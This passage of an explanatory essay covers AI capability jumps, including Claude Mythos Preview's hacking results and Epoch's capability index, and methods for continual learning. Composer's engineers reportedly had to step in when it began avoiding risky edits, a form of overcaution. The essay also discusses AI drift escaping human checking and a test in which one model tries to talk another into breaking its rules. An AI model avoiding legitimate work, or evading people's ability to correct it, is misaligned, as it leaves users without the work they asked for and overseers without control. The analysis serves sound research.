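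Pope also disputes the claim about alignment. He argues that a modern person's brain has been learning from modern surroundings since birth, so in machine-learning terms that person is a new training run on different data rather than an ancient human who has moved to a city. On this view, condom use isn't an example of a trained system going wrong in unfamiliar conditions. Pope prefers evidence from AI itself. He lists eight alignment techniques and eleven advances in capability and predicts that none of the advances would ruin any of the techniques, though he wants researchers to test the pairs.

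The data-seeking route worries him more than automated research, because models get their values largely from their training data, and a system that keeps choosing its own data could drift in ways that are hard to predict. This makes his reply about condoms somewhat less reassuring. Like a modern person, an AI that kept learning after release would always be training on data from a world it was helping to change.

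### Byrnes and the absent designer

Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, agrees with Pope that evolution is too different from AI training to be a good guide. He prefers to compare the genome to code that a programmer writes, and a lifetime of learning to a training run. In this comparison, evolution is at most an automated search over a few settings in the code.

But Byrnes thinks the objection leaves out much of what made culture powerful. People not only produce ideas and pass them on but also select the ones that work and keep building on them, with no obvious limit. Language models already handle ideas at high bandwidth, as people do, but when he wrote in January 2025, released models lacked cumulative selection. A person who realises that a belief makes no sense can discard it permanently, whereas a model could do so only within its context window, and any lasting change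 had to come from its developers.

Byrnes gives the example of a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper, who would come out knowing more mathematics without any new data. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, similarly improved at chess by playing against itself, which worked because the rules always settle who has won. In mathematics, software can check whether a proof is valid. Law, military strategy and business have no such automatic check, so people have to judge whether an idea is coherent, and their judgement improves with practice. Byrnes therefore objects to treating new data as the main limit on an AI's progress. Some scientists learn far more from each measurement than others, and in his own neuroscience research, he often finds that published papers already contain the data but nobody has analysed it well.

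He replaces evolution with a story about Ev, a demigod who designs humans 100,000 years ago. She gives them a powerful learning algorithm and innate drives such as hunger and an aversion to pain. She tests them in Africa, leaves, and returns in 2025 to find that they have nuclear weapons, ice cream and hormonal birth control. Nobody gave them bigger brains or new training data while she was gone. They still like sweet food, as she intended, but much of what they do with their drives would astonish her.

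Pope's bottleneck may explain why this growth began, but Byrnes points out that the growth hasn't stopped. He is confident that if Ev left for another 100,000 years, she would be even more surprised when she returned. For AI, the important transition would be to systems that can learn in any field without a person supplying the judgement. He distinguishes this from AI systems doing AI research, which he compares to early humans breeding more intelligent descendants. So his version of the sharp left turn is about learning within a system, although the first system able to do it might well arrive as a new model generation. He says one training run with a better method could be enough, but he would bet on a more gradual transition, perhaps over a couple of years.

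AI developers can be present while a system learns, whereas Ev was absent throughout. If people check each step, the system can learn only about as fast as they can check, and they can correct its goals as it discovers new options. Byrnes accepts that this would make a big difference but doubts that it will last, because an AI can't run a company unless it can keep working out things that nobody predicted. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* uses "slack" for the room a learning process has before something corrects it, and suggests measuring it, perhaps by counting unsupervised computations between rewarded actions. This measurement would be useful, but as one commenter replied, it would not settle the argument, because the pessimists also doubt that people can and will act on what they see.

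Part of Byrnes's description of AI is now out of date. In January 2025 he could still write that no AI had autonomously proved a long-standing mathematical conjecture, but OpenAI's models have since answered a series of open questions. However, answers in mathematics can be checked unusually reliably, so this doesn't tell us much about learning in fields that lack a good way to check them.

### Would pooled experience be like culture?

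Today's AI systems resemble the animals in Pope's account in that a frozen model may work out something useful during a session and lose it at the end, while other copies work out the same thing again. Pope's calculations cover training compute, so they leave out this loss. Pooling what the copies learn would reduce the loss and could pass lessons on more completely than culture does. A child needs many years to learn a fraction of what earlier generations knew, whereas a developer can deploy the same updated weights to every user at once.

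Pooling could even be more abrupt than culture was. When an early human died, any knowledge that nobody else had was lost. A company can keep records of its model's work, and if it discovered a much better way to learn from them, it could apply the method to several years of records at once. However, a developer may have promised not to train on some customers' data. It would also still have to do the training, because a frozen model's weights don't change as it works, whereas an animal's brain turns experience into skill during its life.

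Another difference is that the first people with culture had almost nothing to inherit, whereas a language model begins with a large share of what humanity has written down. Pooled experience would mostly supply what people don't write down, such as how an experienced accountant deals with a client whose records make no sense. This could be extremely valuable, but it would add to an already large stock of knowledge.

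Developers also train on some usage data already. In Pope's calculation, the speed of cultural progress depends on the share of learning that survives, and humans went from almost nothing to perhaps one part in ten thousand. If a developer already captures 1% of the useful lessons in its users' sessions, perfect pooling could increase the flow of lessons by a factor of 100 at most. If it captures 10%, the limit is a factor of ten. The true share is unknown. Those increases would be large but far below a factor of 100,000, and more lessons don't translate directly into more ability, because many will be repeats.

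Composer is the nearest thing to a test. Its gains so far are modest and don't look much like the start of culture, though early culture wouldn't have looked impressive after a few months either. Cursor's engineers also do much of the selection that Byrnes considers essential, and they had to step in when Composer began avoiding risky edits. While people do the selecting, a pooled system can spread lessons much faster than anyone can check whether they are good. Such a system would resemble culture much more closely if it could judge lessons itself, including in fields with no automatic check, and use each lesson to learn the next.

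## How large have the jumps between released models been?

Evolution produced humans only once, but developers have released well over a hundred language models since 2023, so we can check how often ability has jumped from one model to the next. This requires a scale that covers all the models, and no single test provides one. Early models score close to zero on any test hard enough for the newest models, which get almost full marks on the tests that suited the early ones.

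### A scale made from many tests

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests, or benchmarks, into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where examiners may need to compare pupils who sat different papers. It gives each model an ability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a, then looks for the values that best fit all the known results. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

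score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Models don't all have to take the same tests, as long as enough of the tests overlap. Epoch set the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (released in June 2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (August 2025).

The same improvement in a model can look like a large or small jump, depending on the benchmark's steepness, a. Suppose two benchmarks both have a difficulty of 155, and a model improves from 150 to 160. If a is 0.4, its score rises from 12% to 88%. If a is 0.1, its score rises from 38% to 62%. A newspaper that reported only the steeper benchmark would describe the improvement as a breakthrough. Epoch AI points out that models soon reach the ceiling of a steep benchmark.

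Index scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, a score of 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. That interval spans more than five months of progress at the current rate.

### The frontier since GPT-5

The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. The table lists every model that set a record from GPT-5 onwards and compares its score with Epoch's trend line on its release date. The last column converts the difference into months at 14 points a year. GPT-6 Astra's score comes from a later Epoch entry, and the trend line is an extrapolation after June 2026.

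| Model | Release | ECI | Trend line | Months ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 | 0 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.3 | 152.4 | −1.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 154.1 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 155.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.2 | 157.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 158.2 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 | 1.3 |
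| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 | 0.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 165.3 | 1.4 |

None of these looks like a jump. The largest lead over the trend was about six weeks. From the first reasoning model to Fable 5, a new record came every seven or eight weeks on average and beat the old one by about two points, a margin smaller than the uncertainty in most of the scores.

There are two reasons not to read too much into this. Epoch fitted the trend line to these same models, except Astra, so they were bound to lie close to it on average. The index is also too imprecise to detect a small jump. In June 2026, a new record would have needed to be about four months ahead of the trend to fall outside Epoch's 90% range for the next model.

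The clearest jump came at the start of the series. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, scored 142.7 when the trend line for models without written reasoning was at about 134.3. Those models were improving by about six points a year, so o1 was roughly 16 months ahead of their trend. But it was only about a month ahead of the steeper line that Epoch later fitted to reasoning models. Nobody could have known in December 2024 which comparison would be the useful one. AI Impacts found that in older technologies, too, a change in the rate of progress nearly always came with a jump.

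The acceleration itself is more certain than its date. Epoch AI found that the best score across all types of model began rising 90% faster in April 2024, several months before the first reasoning model was released. The task length measured by METR began growing 40% faster in October 2024.

Epoch's line reaches 168 in mid-November 2026 and 170 at the end of the year. A model released in mid-November would have needed to score about 174 to fall outside the expected range. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, scored only slightly higher than Gemini 4 Carbon on a separate index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026).

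### Claude Mythos Preview

The table omits the best candidate for a jump in 2026 because the public could not use the model. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but restricted it to partners that maintain important software, mainly because it was so good at breaking into computer systems. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the jump in capabilities was larger than at most earlier releases.

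To measure the change, Anthropic made its own version of the ECI from hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and about 300 models. It kept only the Claude models that had set a new company record and plotted their scores against time. It then split the timeline at a breakpoint, fitted a straight line to each part, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 1 would mean that progress had continued at the same rate. Anthropic tried each of the three models before Mythos as the breakpoint and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3.

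The range is wide because there is so little data after the break. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the rate rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4, but the line after the break depends almost entirely on two models released two months apart. A two-point error in Mythos's score would change a slope measured over two months by 12 points a year, compared with about five for a slope measured over the four and a half months since Opus 4.5.

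Anthropic used a simpler measure nine days later, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7. It fitted a single line to its eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6 and got a slope of 13.6 points a year. Mythos was 5.8 points above that line:

5.8 / 13.6 ≈ 0.43 years, or about five months

Some commentators have instead described eight months of progress in two. Their figure comes from the largest slope ratio, since two months at 4.28 times the old speed would deliver what used to take 8.6 months. The two figures differ partly because they count different things. A model that is five months ahead of trend, two months after its predecessor, has made seven months of progress in two. The rest of the difference comes from the very steep line between Opus 4.6 and Mythos. Five months ahead is probably the better figure, because it doesn't require estimating a new rate from a single release.

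A lead of five months counts as a jump, though a very small one beside those in older technologies.

### Why Mythos was ahead

Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to human research. The people responsible told Anthropic in interviews that the AI models available at the time had not helped them significantly. This explanation has the most direct evidence, but it is also the hardest for anyone else to check, because Anthropic gave more detail to outside reviewers and did not publish the advances.

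Mythos may also have been larger than Anthropic's earlier models. Leaked material reportedly placed it in a new tier above Opus, which had been the company's largest. If so, some of the bend in Anthropic's trend line came from the increase in size. One outside guess put Mythos's training computation at about 10²⁷ FLOPs, roughly what the industry's longer trend would have predicted for a leading model by then, so it could have been unusually large for Anthropic but not for the industry.

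If a better research method caused the jump, it should soon improve the company's other models too, whereas a larger model would raise the record once, after which progress should continue at roughly the old rate. Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos and was only 1.0 point above Anthropic's old trend line, which is less than a month's progress and within the margin of error. This seems to favour size as the explanation, but a research advance could have come too late for Opus 4.7, or could work only in a stage of training that Opus 4.7 didn't repeat.

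Anthropic was also catching up. On Epoch's public index, Opus 4.6 was nearly two months behind the industry's trend line when it came out, and Opus 4.7 was more than three months behind. Fable 5 then took first place in June. It was the first Anthropic model to lead the index since Claude 3.5 Sonnet two years earlier, according to ProPakistani. A company that is behind can improve a lot by adopting what its rivals already do, and its own trend line will then show a jump even though the industry has not sped up.

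Mythos scored about eight points more than Opus 4.6 on Anthropic's scale. If a point meant the same on Epoch's scale, Mythos would have scored about 163 there, roughly three months ahead of the industry and still within Epoch's expected range. But Anthropic cautions that the two scales are not directly comparable, because few models and tests connect them. The technology writer Ramez Naam used a Claude model to convert the scores and also found that Mythos looked less impressive on Epoch's public scale. His conversion is weak evidence, though, because it appears to contain at least one error. Its score for Claude 3 Opus does not match the model's public score.

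The choice of tests could also have exaggerated the jump. Most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy to measure Mythos well, and Anthropic says its choice of benchmarks is its greatest source of uncertainty. It refitted the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and got large error bars for Mythos. The upward bend remained in the checks, but its size varied a lot. A company may also unintentionally tune its models to the tests it runs every day.

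Public scores that include refused tasks, by contrast, probably understate what the underlying model can do. Fable 5 refuses some requests about cybersecurity and biology, and testers can either let an older model, Opus 4.8, answer in its place or count the refusal as a failure. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the older model answered in its place on roughly 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's index.

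Scores since April don't support the most worrying explanation, that AI had begun to speed up AI research enough to put progress on a permanently steeper path. At 67 points a year, the best score would have risen by more than 27 points between the announcement of Mythos and the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Epoch's frontier rose by about 8.5 points in the six months from GPT-5.4 Pro to Astra, compared with about seven expected from the trend. Those figures are compatible with some help from AI, but not with a lasting fourfold acceleration.

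The most likely explanation is that Anthropic trained a larger model with some new methods when it was behind its competitors. That would explain why the gain was large for Anthropic, modest for the industry and not followed by a series of similar gains.

### A larger lead in hacking

Mythos was further ahead in cybersecurity than in general ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into a separate index and estimated that Mythos was seven months ahead of a trend that began in early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5, which came out two weeks later, was two or three months ahead.

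Many people nevertheless thought that Mythos and GPT-5.5 were about equally good at hacking, partly because they were discussing different versions of Mythos. Some testers had an early version that was close to GPT-5.5, but the version Anthropic's partners received in April was much stronger. Scores on several of the tests were also near the maximum, so even a large difference in ability would have produced only a small difference in score. The gap became clear when researchers released harder tests, such as ExploitBench, which contains 41 real flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript.

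The lead is best established for exploitation, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. Anthropic tested this on flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser. It gave Mythos 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had discovered and ran five trials from each group. To succeed fully, Mythos had to run its own code and copy a secret file. It reliably produced working attacks, while in earlier work Opus 4.6 had done so only twice in several hundred attempts.

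However, almost all of Mythos's successes used the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed them, Mythos still did better than the earlier models. Across the experiments, it exploited four different flaws, compared with one for Opus 4.6. On CyberGym, where a model reproduces known flaws from a description, the score rose only from 67% to 83%. An attack is another task with many steps, so Mythos may have become only moderately more reliable at each step.

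The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated computer networks in which an attacker has to complete a long chain of steps. Epoch AI reports that the April version of Mythos completed one of these, called Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten. Epoch could not include this result in its index because AISI did not give the average number of steps Mythos completed. In separate tests by outside partners, an early version of Mythos became the first model to finish a simulated corporate network attack that would take an expert more than ten hours. It failed on a network that simulated industrial equipment. Anthropic notes that the simulations lacked many of the defences that real networks have.

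Evidence about finding new flaws is more mixed. At 21 large organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search their software, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that Mythos found more than the project's existing tools. Epoch concludes that the improvement may lie mainly in fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws are serious.

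So the same model was five months ahead on Anthropic's general index, seven months ahead on Epoch's cyber index, and perhaps hardly ahead at all on the job the curl developers gave it.

### From 0.5% to 62.7% in six months

ARC-AGI-3 is a more extreme example. It places an AI system in simple game-like environments without instructions, so it has to discover the rules by playing. People can solve all of the environments. When the test came out in March 2026, the best model, Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September. Over those six months, Epoch's general index stayed close to its trend line.

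Both can be true under the index's formula. For a score to rise from 0.5% to 62.7%, a(C − D) has to rise by 5.8. Opus 4.6 has an ECI of 155 and Astra has 167, so a steepness of just under 0.5 would be enough. That is not much steeper than the first of the two imaginary benchmarks above. But the fit isn't perfect, since the curve would give Opus 5 about 11% instead of 30%. Developers may also have started working on the abilities ARC-AGI-3 measures as soon as they saw how badly their models did.

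Scores also depend on the harness, the software that presents a test to the model and carries out its moves. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, which the ARC Prize Foundation uses to compare models from different companies. On the same day, the foundation also tested Astra with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context, and it scored 99.9%. The weights were the same in both tests, so the extra 37 points came from the software around the model. That difference is larger than the gain from Opus 5 to Astra on the standard harness.

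This is perhaps unsurprising, since the test depends on remembering what earlier moves revealed. OpenAI released a related feature for its programming tool, Codex, that lets Astra keep notes when its context window fills up and search earlier context. Better context management can thus produce an improvement much like a jump between generations without another training run.

Astra improved much less on other measures. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of ordinary computer use, OpenAI reports 72.6% for Astra and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, its model from July, although Astra needed only about 40 minutes per task instead of 75. A company that cared about cost might value the time saved more than the higher score. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that Astra scored six points higher than Sol on the company's index, but only tied with a rival model released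 days earlier.

Anthropic's Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, about ten weeks after Fable 5.1, also improved unevenly. According to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, its score rose from 56.3% to 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, a programming test, and from 27.6% to 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot. Anthropic says the RoboDojo improvement extended to tasks on which it had never explicitly trained the model.

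Cybersecurity, the area Mythos was best known for, improved less this time. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2, which is the same model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards, found 14.4% more flaws than Mythos 5.1 on one of Anthropic's internal tests. On the company's other cybersecurity tests, it was roughly level with Opus 5.5, a cheaper model from September. The apparent size of the jump therefore depends on the test chosen, from huge on the robot test to almost nothing on those other cybersecurity tests. The figures also come from Anthropic, which has some freedom to choose which results to announce.

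### Use inside the company before release

Release dates add a further distortion because laboratories use their models internally before releasing them. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos widely on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's own systems. This was 19 days after Opus 4.6 came out and six weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos. The general public got access to Fable 5 on 9 June, 15 weeks after that first internal version.

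If a laboratory's best model improves by one point a month and the public always gets it three months late, the public curve is three points below the private one but equally smooth. The public curve becomes uneven when the delay changes or the laboratory skips a release. If the laboratory cut its delay from three months to one, outsiders would suddenly receive two extra months of progress, even though its models were improving at the same rate as before.

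Anthropic's releases in the spring of 2026 had this effect. While Mythos remained restricted, the company sold the public two less capable models, Opus 4.7 in April and Opus 4.8 in late May. Epoch AI scores Opus 4.8 at 157.7 and Fable 5, released 12 days later, at 162.5. Customers who used only Anthropic's public models saw four months of progress in those 12 days. Anthropic's staff had used a version of Mythos since February, so for them the change began before either Opus model came out.

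The size of the Mythos jump depends on the date used. If Mythos is plotted at 24 February, it had six fewer weeks to improve, and its lead over Anthropic's old trend grows from about five months to six and a half. This comparison would be fair only if every earlier model were also plotted by its internal date, and Anthropic has generally plotted its models by release date. The February version was also an early one. On cybersecurity tests, early Mythos was much closer to GPT-5.5 than to the model that partners received in April, so much of that lead may have appeared while only Anthropic and a few testers had access to it.

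## How can a deployed model learn, and how well does it work?

GPT-6 Astra gained 37 points on ARC-AGI-3 from better context management, but this would count as continual learning only if the gain lasted after the task ended. A model that learns on the job must keep new lessons without losing old ones, get some feedback on whether its work was good, and be affordable to run. Researchers have partial solutions to each problem, but mostly in small models and on narrow tasks.

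### Losing old abilities and the ability to learn

A neural network stores information across its weights, so changing them to teach it something new can disrupt what it learned before. Researchers first observed this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and Transformer reports that modern language models still have it. The human brain avoids the worst of it by splitting learning between two regions. The hippocampus stores new memories quickly in largely separate groups of neurons, while the neocortex changes more gradually. An ordinary language model has no counterpart to the hippocampus.

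*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) measured forgetting in a model with eight billion weights that learned from five groups of 20 scenarios, one group after another. For each of the first four groups, the paper compared the best pass rate the model had reached since training on that group with its pass rate at the end. With a training algorithm called REINFORCE++, the average drop was 8.3 percentage points. A model that had reached 60% on the first group might therefore finish at about 52%. All the scenarios were of the same kind, and a model that moved between less similar tasks, such as from invoices to poetry, might lose more.

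There are several ways to reduce forgetting, which Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem*, review. One is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data. This works well in practice, but a company has to store the old data and may not have permission to keep it. Another is to give each new task its own small set of weights. A third is to penalise changes to the weights that matter most for existing abilities, for example by minimising

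error on new examples + λ Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ\*)²

Here θᵢ\* is the old value of a weight, θᵢ is its new value, and Fᵢ estimates how much the old abilities depend on it. A larger λ protects those abilities better but limits how much the model can learn.

Loss of plasticity is a different problem, in which a network can become worse at learning anything new after many rounds of training, even if it still remembers the old material. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to interference that builds up and makes the network's internal representations rigid. After several years, the invoice firm's model might still handle every old format but need far more examples than before to learn a new one. A run of 100 scenarios, like the one in *CLaaS*, is much too short to show whether this would happen.

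Jiang and colleagues also describe a conflict between learning in deployment and replacing models with newer ones. When a stronger generation arrives, a firm that has trained its own copy for a year can either keep the old model, with its lower ceiling, or move to the new one and repeat much of the specialised training. Written notes are easier to transfer because the new model can read them.

### Work that nobody scores

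Everyday work rarely produces the scores that reinforcement learning needs. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) points out that a deployed model usually gets only text feedback, such as an error message or a description of what happened. The developer also normally can't retry the task in the customer's computer systems.

GRPO, a popular training algorithm, can't be used when a model gets only one try, because it has the model attempt the same problem several times and then reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. An assistant that has just emailed a client can't send seven other versions to see which gets the best reply. Fallah and colleagues therefore used algorithms that can learn from a single attempt.

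Even when users react, their reactions may be hard to interpret, since a user who stops complaining may be satisfied or may have given up. Timing will also matter more as tasks get longer. Jackson and colleagues say that Composer currently gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but they expect future users to check in only every few hours or less often. They think this rarer feedback will be clearer because users will be judging a finished piece of work.

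### The price of a private copy

The third obstacle is the cost of serving, which means running a model for its users. To produce each new token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, and one reading can serve many users at once. Companies therefore process many requests together, a practice known as batching. As a rough approximation, if B sequences of text share a batch, the chip time needed for one token in each sequence is

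max(R, B × c) / B

where R is the time needed to read the weights and c is the time needed to do the calculations for one sequence. While B × c is smaller than R, the chip spends part of its time waiting for memory, and another user costs almost nothing to add.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, makes back-of-the-envelope estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 runs efficiently only when it processes more than 2,400 sequences at once, and that a person using a private copy alone might need over 100 times as much computing for the same work. The increase is probably less than 2,400-fold because DeepSeek V3 is a sparse model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, so the chip doesn't have to read them all for a lone user's request.

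Users can share a batch only if they share the weights. If a customer's use of a shared model costs £10 a month in computing, the same use could cost £1,000 a month once learning has changed all the weights in that customer's copy. A large firm could avoid most of the extra cost by filling its own batches. For example, 240 employees each running ten AI agents would produce 2,400 sequences. Patel concludes that personalised weights will strongly favour large organisations.

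The estimate applies when learning changes weights throughout the model. If a customer's lessons fit in a small added set of weights, the large base model can still process everyone's requests together. Pooling also avoids the problem, because all users share one updated model.

### Lessons kept as text

The cheapest place to store a lesson is the model's input. Tu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement*, tested how much a model can learn this way while it works on a single question. The model answers, gets feedback, and then sees the question again along with all its earlier answers and the feedback on them. It can repeat this up to 20 times. Each new answer comes from the distribution

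aₜ ~ P(aₜ | Q, (a₀, f₀), …, (aₜ₋₁, fₜ₋₁))

where Q is the question, a is an answer and f is the feedback on it. The weights never change.

The study covered eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on six tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge. When the models criticised their own answers, they did 5.6% better on average than when they retried without feedback, and they cost 19% less to run. Most of the gain came in the first few attempts. On the two programming tests, the average score was 66.4% without feedback, 73.4% with self-criticism, and 75.0% when the models could see whether their code passed a public set of tests.

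Outside feedback of this kind, or simply being told whether an answer was right, raised the overall gain to 11.1%. Tu and colleagues treat that as an upper limit, but it may be too high. GPQA Diamond, one of the six tests, offers four possible answers to each question, so a model could get the right one by the fourth attempt just by ruling out its wrong answers.

When the researchers gave models false feedback, telling them that every answer was wrong or that every answer was right, scores fell by an average of 7.6% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and 2.6% on GPQA Diamond. Models that were already better at a task tended to gain more from feedback, with an average correlation of 0.5, but eight models are too few to establish a general rule.

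These gains appear in several subjects and in models from different companies, but they don't last, because the model starts the next question without the record of the previous one. *Chain-of-Experience* is therefore evidence about how well models use feedback, not about whether they can accumulate experience.

Systems that carried notes from one question to the next did less well in the same study. Two of them, Dynamic Cheatsheet and Agentic Context Engineering, keep a running file of strategies that have worked before. They averaged 62.7% and 64.0%, below the 66.8% that models got by retrying without feedback. But retrying used far more computation, so the notes would have been the better choice for someone paying for the tokens. On AIME 2025, Dynamic Cheatsheet scored 74.7% with 11,000 tokens, while retrying without feedback scored 74.1% with 107,000.

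Other experiments have found that raw records of past work transfer poorly. In the *CLaaS* study, putting earlier scenarios into the model's context lowered its final pass rate from 27.2% to 24.1%. *Continual Self-Improvement with Lightweight Experiential Latent Memories* (Dorovatas, Kalaj and Aljundi, 2026) found that stored reasoning from old mathematics problems barely helped with new ones, even after the model had reflected on it. These results call for some caution because both teams were promoting a rival method, and researchers tend to spend more effort on their own method than on the one they hope to beat.

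Dong and colleagues found that notes containing general lessons worked much better than complete records of earlier attempts. In two simple text games, a model's pass rate rose as it collected more lessons, then levelled off as the notes filled its context window.

Patel thinks notes have a deeper limit. He imagines a line of students who have never played the saxophone. Each has one session, writes advice for the next student and leaves. He argues that no set of notes will let the last student play well at the first attempt, however long the line gets, because some of the experience has to go into the brain. The argument is good for skills that take practice but weaker for dating invoices, where the model only needs to know what the firm prefers.

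### Small sets of added weights

An adapter falls between notes and retraining. The most common kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), adds the product of two thin tables, B and A, to a large table of frozen weights, W, so the model uses W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, they contain 131,072 weights in total, 0.8% as many. According to Transformer, an adapter uses about as much memory as a short phone video.

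*CLaaS*, short for "continual learning as a service", updates a LoRA adapter while the model is in use. The system runs in a loop:

1. The model deals with a scenario once, and an automatic checker scores the result.
2. The system adds the record and its score to a store of recent experience.
3. When the store contains enough records, a separate process draws some at random and adjusts the adapter to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.
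4. The running model loads the new adapter and continues with the next scenario.
5. The system discards records when the store is full or when the adapter has changed too many times since they were made.

The reuse in step 3 gets more out of each experience, which is valuable when the model can attempt a scenario only once. However, an old record describes the behaviour of an earlier version. The algorithm corrects for this with the ratio

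ρ = probability of the response under the new version / probability under the old version

and limits how far an extreme ratio can affect an update. The correction works only up to a point. With REINFORCE++, performance improved as records stayed in the store for up to 25 updates, but training became unstable when they stayed for 50.

Fallah and colleagues tested the system on Qwen3-8B, an openly available model. The model had to follow complicated rules in its instructions while a second model tried to talk it into breaking them. The attacker adapted as the defender improved, so defenses that had worked might later fail. Before any training, the attacker cut Qwen's pass rate from 54.3% to 27.2%. The table gives averages over nine trials of 100 scenarios each. PPO and SDPO are two other training algorithms.

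| Method | Pass rate on later, unseen scenarios | Forgetting | Final pass rate on all scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | – | – | 27.2% |
| Examples in context | 28.3% | 8.9 points | 24.1% |
| Adapter, REINFORCE++ | 37.0% | 8.3 points | 43.9% |
| Adapter, PPO | 37.6% | 5.4 points | 49.0% |
| Adapter, SDPO | 61.2% | 4.2 points | 75.2% |

SDPO's final pass rate was three times that of in-context learning, with about half the forgetting. The final rate includes scenarios the model had trained on, so the 61.2% pass rate on unseen scenarios is a better guide to how the model would handle a new attack. That rate is still more than twice the in-context result.

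The choice of algorithm made almost as much difference as the move from text to weights. SDPO uses self-distillation to turn written feedback into guidance about the response, whereas REINFORCE++ learns from a single score. If that score is only pass or fail, the model can learn very little from it about which part of a long conversation went wrong.

In-context learning lost 8.9 points on the forgetting measure even though no weights changed, presumably because the examples in the context were different by the end. The measure compares the final score with the best earlier one, so it also counts some random variation as forgetting. It covers only earlier scenarios from the same set of 100, so a model could have become worse at arithmetic or French without any effect on the table. *CLaaS* is good evidence that a model can adapt quickly to a narrow stream of tasks when a checker scores each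 attempt, but not that it improves broadly.

Dorovatas and colleagues keep lessons even more separate. They store each one as a soft prompt, a short series of trainable numbers that the system places in front of the model's normal input. Each soft prompt is about 0.001% of the model's size, or some 80,000 numbers for a model with eight billion weights.

For each new mathematics problem, the system looks for the stored memory that best matches it. The model answers once with that memory and once without. If the answers differ, a separate verifier scores them and chooses the better one. To create a new memory, the model attempts the problem many times, and the system treats the most common answer as correct. A short round of reinforcement learning then adjusts the soft prompt so that the model reaches that answer more often.

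This requires no answer key, and the base model can't forget anything because its weights don't change. Dorovatas and colleagues report that their system clearly outperformed the unaided model and stored text on difficult mathematics tests, and that memories from one set of problems helped with another. However, some memories turned correct answers into wrong ones, which is why the system needs the verifier.

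Training on majority votes also strengthens the model's mistakes when its most common answer is wrong. The system can count votes only when answers match exactly, as numbers can, so it could not count votes among ten good but different letters to a client. Although these memories last, there is little reason yet to expect the method to work outside subjects with short, definite answers.

Google researchers have tried to build lasting memory into the network itself. Their Titans architecture, from December 2024, adds a small memory module to a frozen core model. The module changes its own weights during use when it receives surprising input. Nested Learning, which Google published in November 2025, uses layers that update at a range of speeds, somewhat like the division between the hippocampus and the neocortex. The fast layers can absorb new information immediately, while the slow ones preserve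 what the model has already learned.

A model based on Nested Learning, called HOPE, beat standard designs on several benchmarks. But it had at most 1.3 billion weights, and the tests did not measure whether it could learn new skills in realistic settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the approach was not a breakthrough and probably just made the model forget a little less. He also warned that a system with several learning processes is hard to control, because it may be unclear which of them caused an error. Nested Learning's lead author, Ali Behrouz, doubted that his results were enough to achieve continual learning.

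### Lessons in the main weights

The most thorough approach is to change the model's main weights. An early example was SEAL, by Adam Zweiger and colleagues (2025). The Rio Times explains that a model using SEAL writes its own training data and then trains on it. SEAL was a forerunner of the models that now edit their own weights directly.

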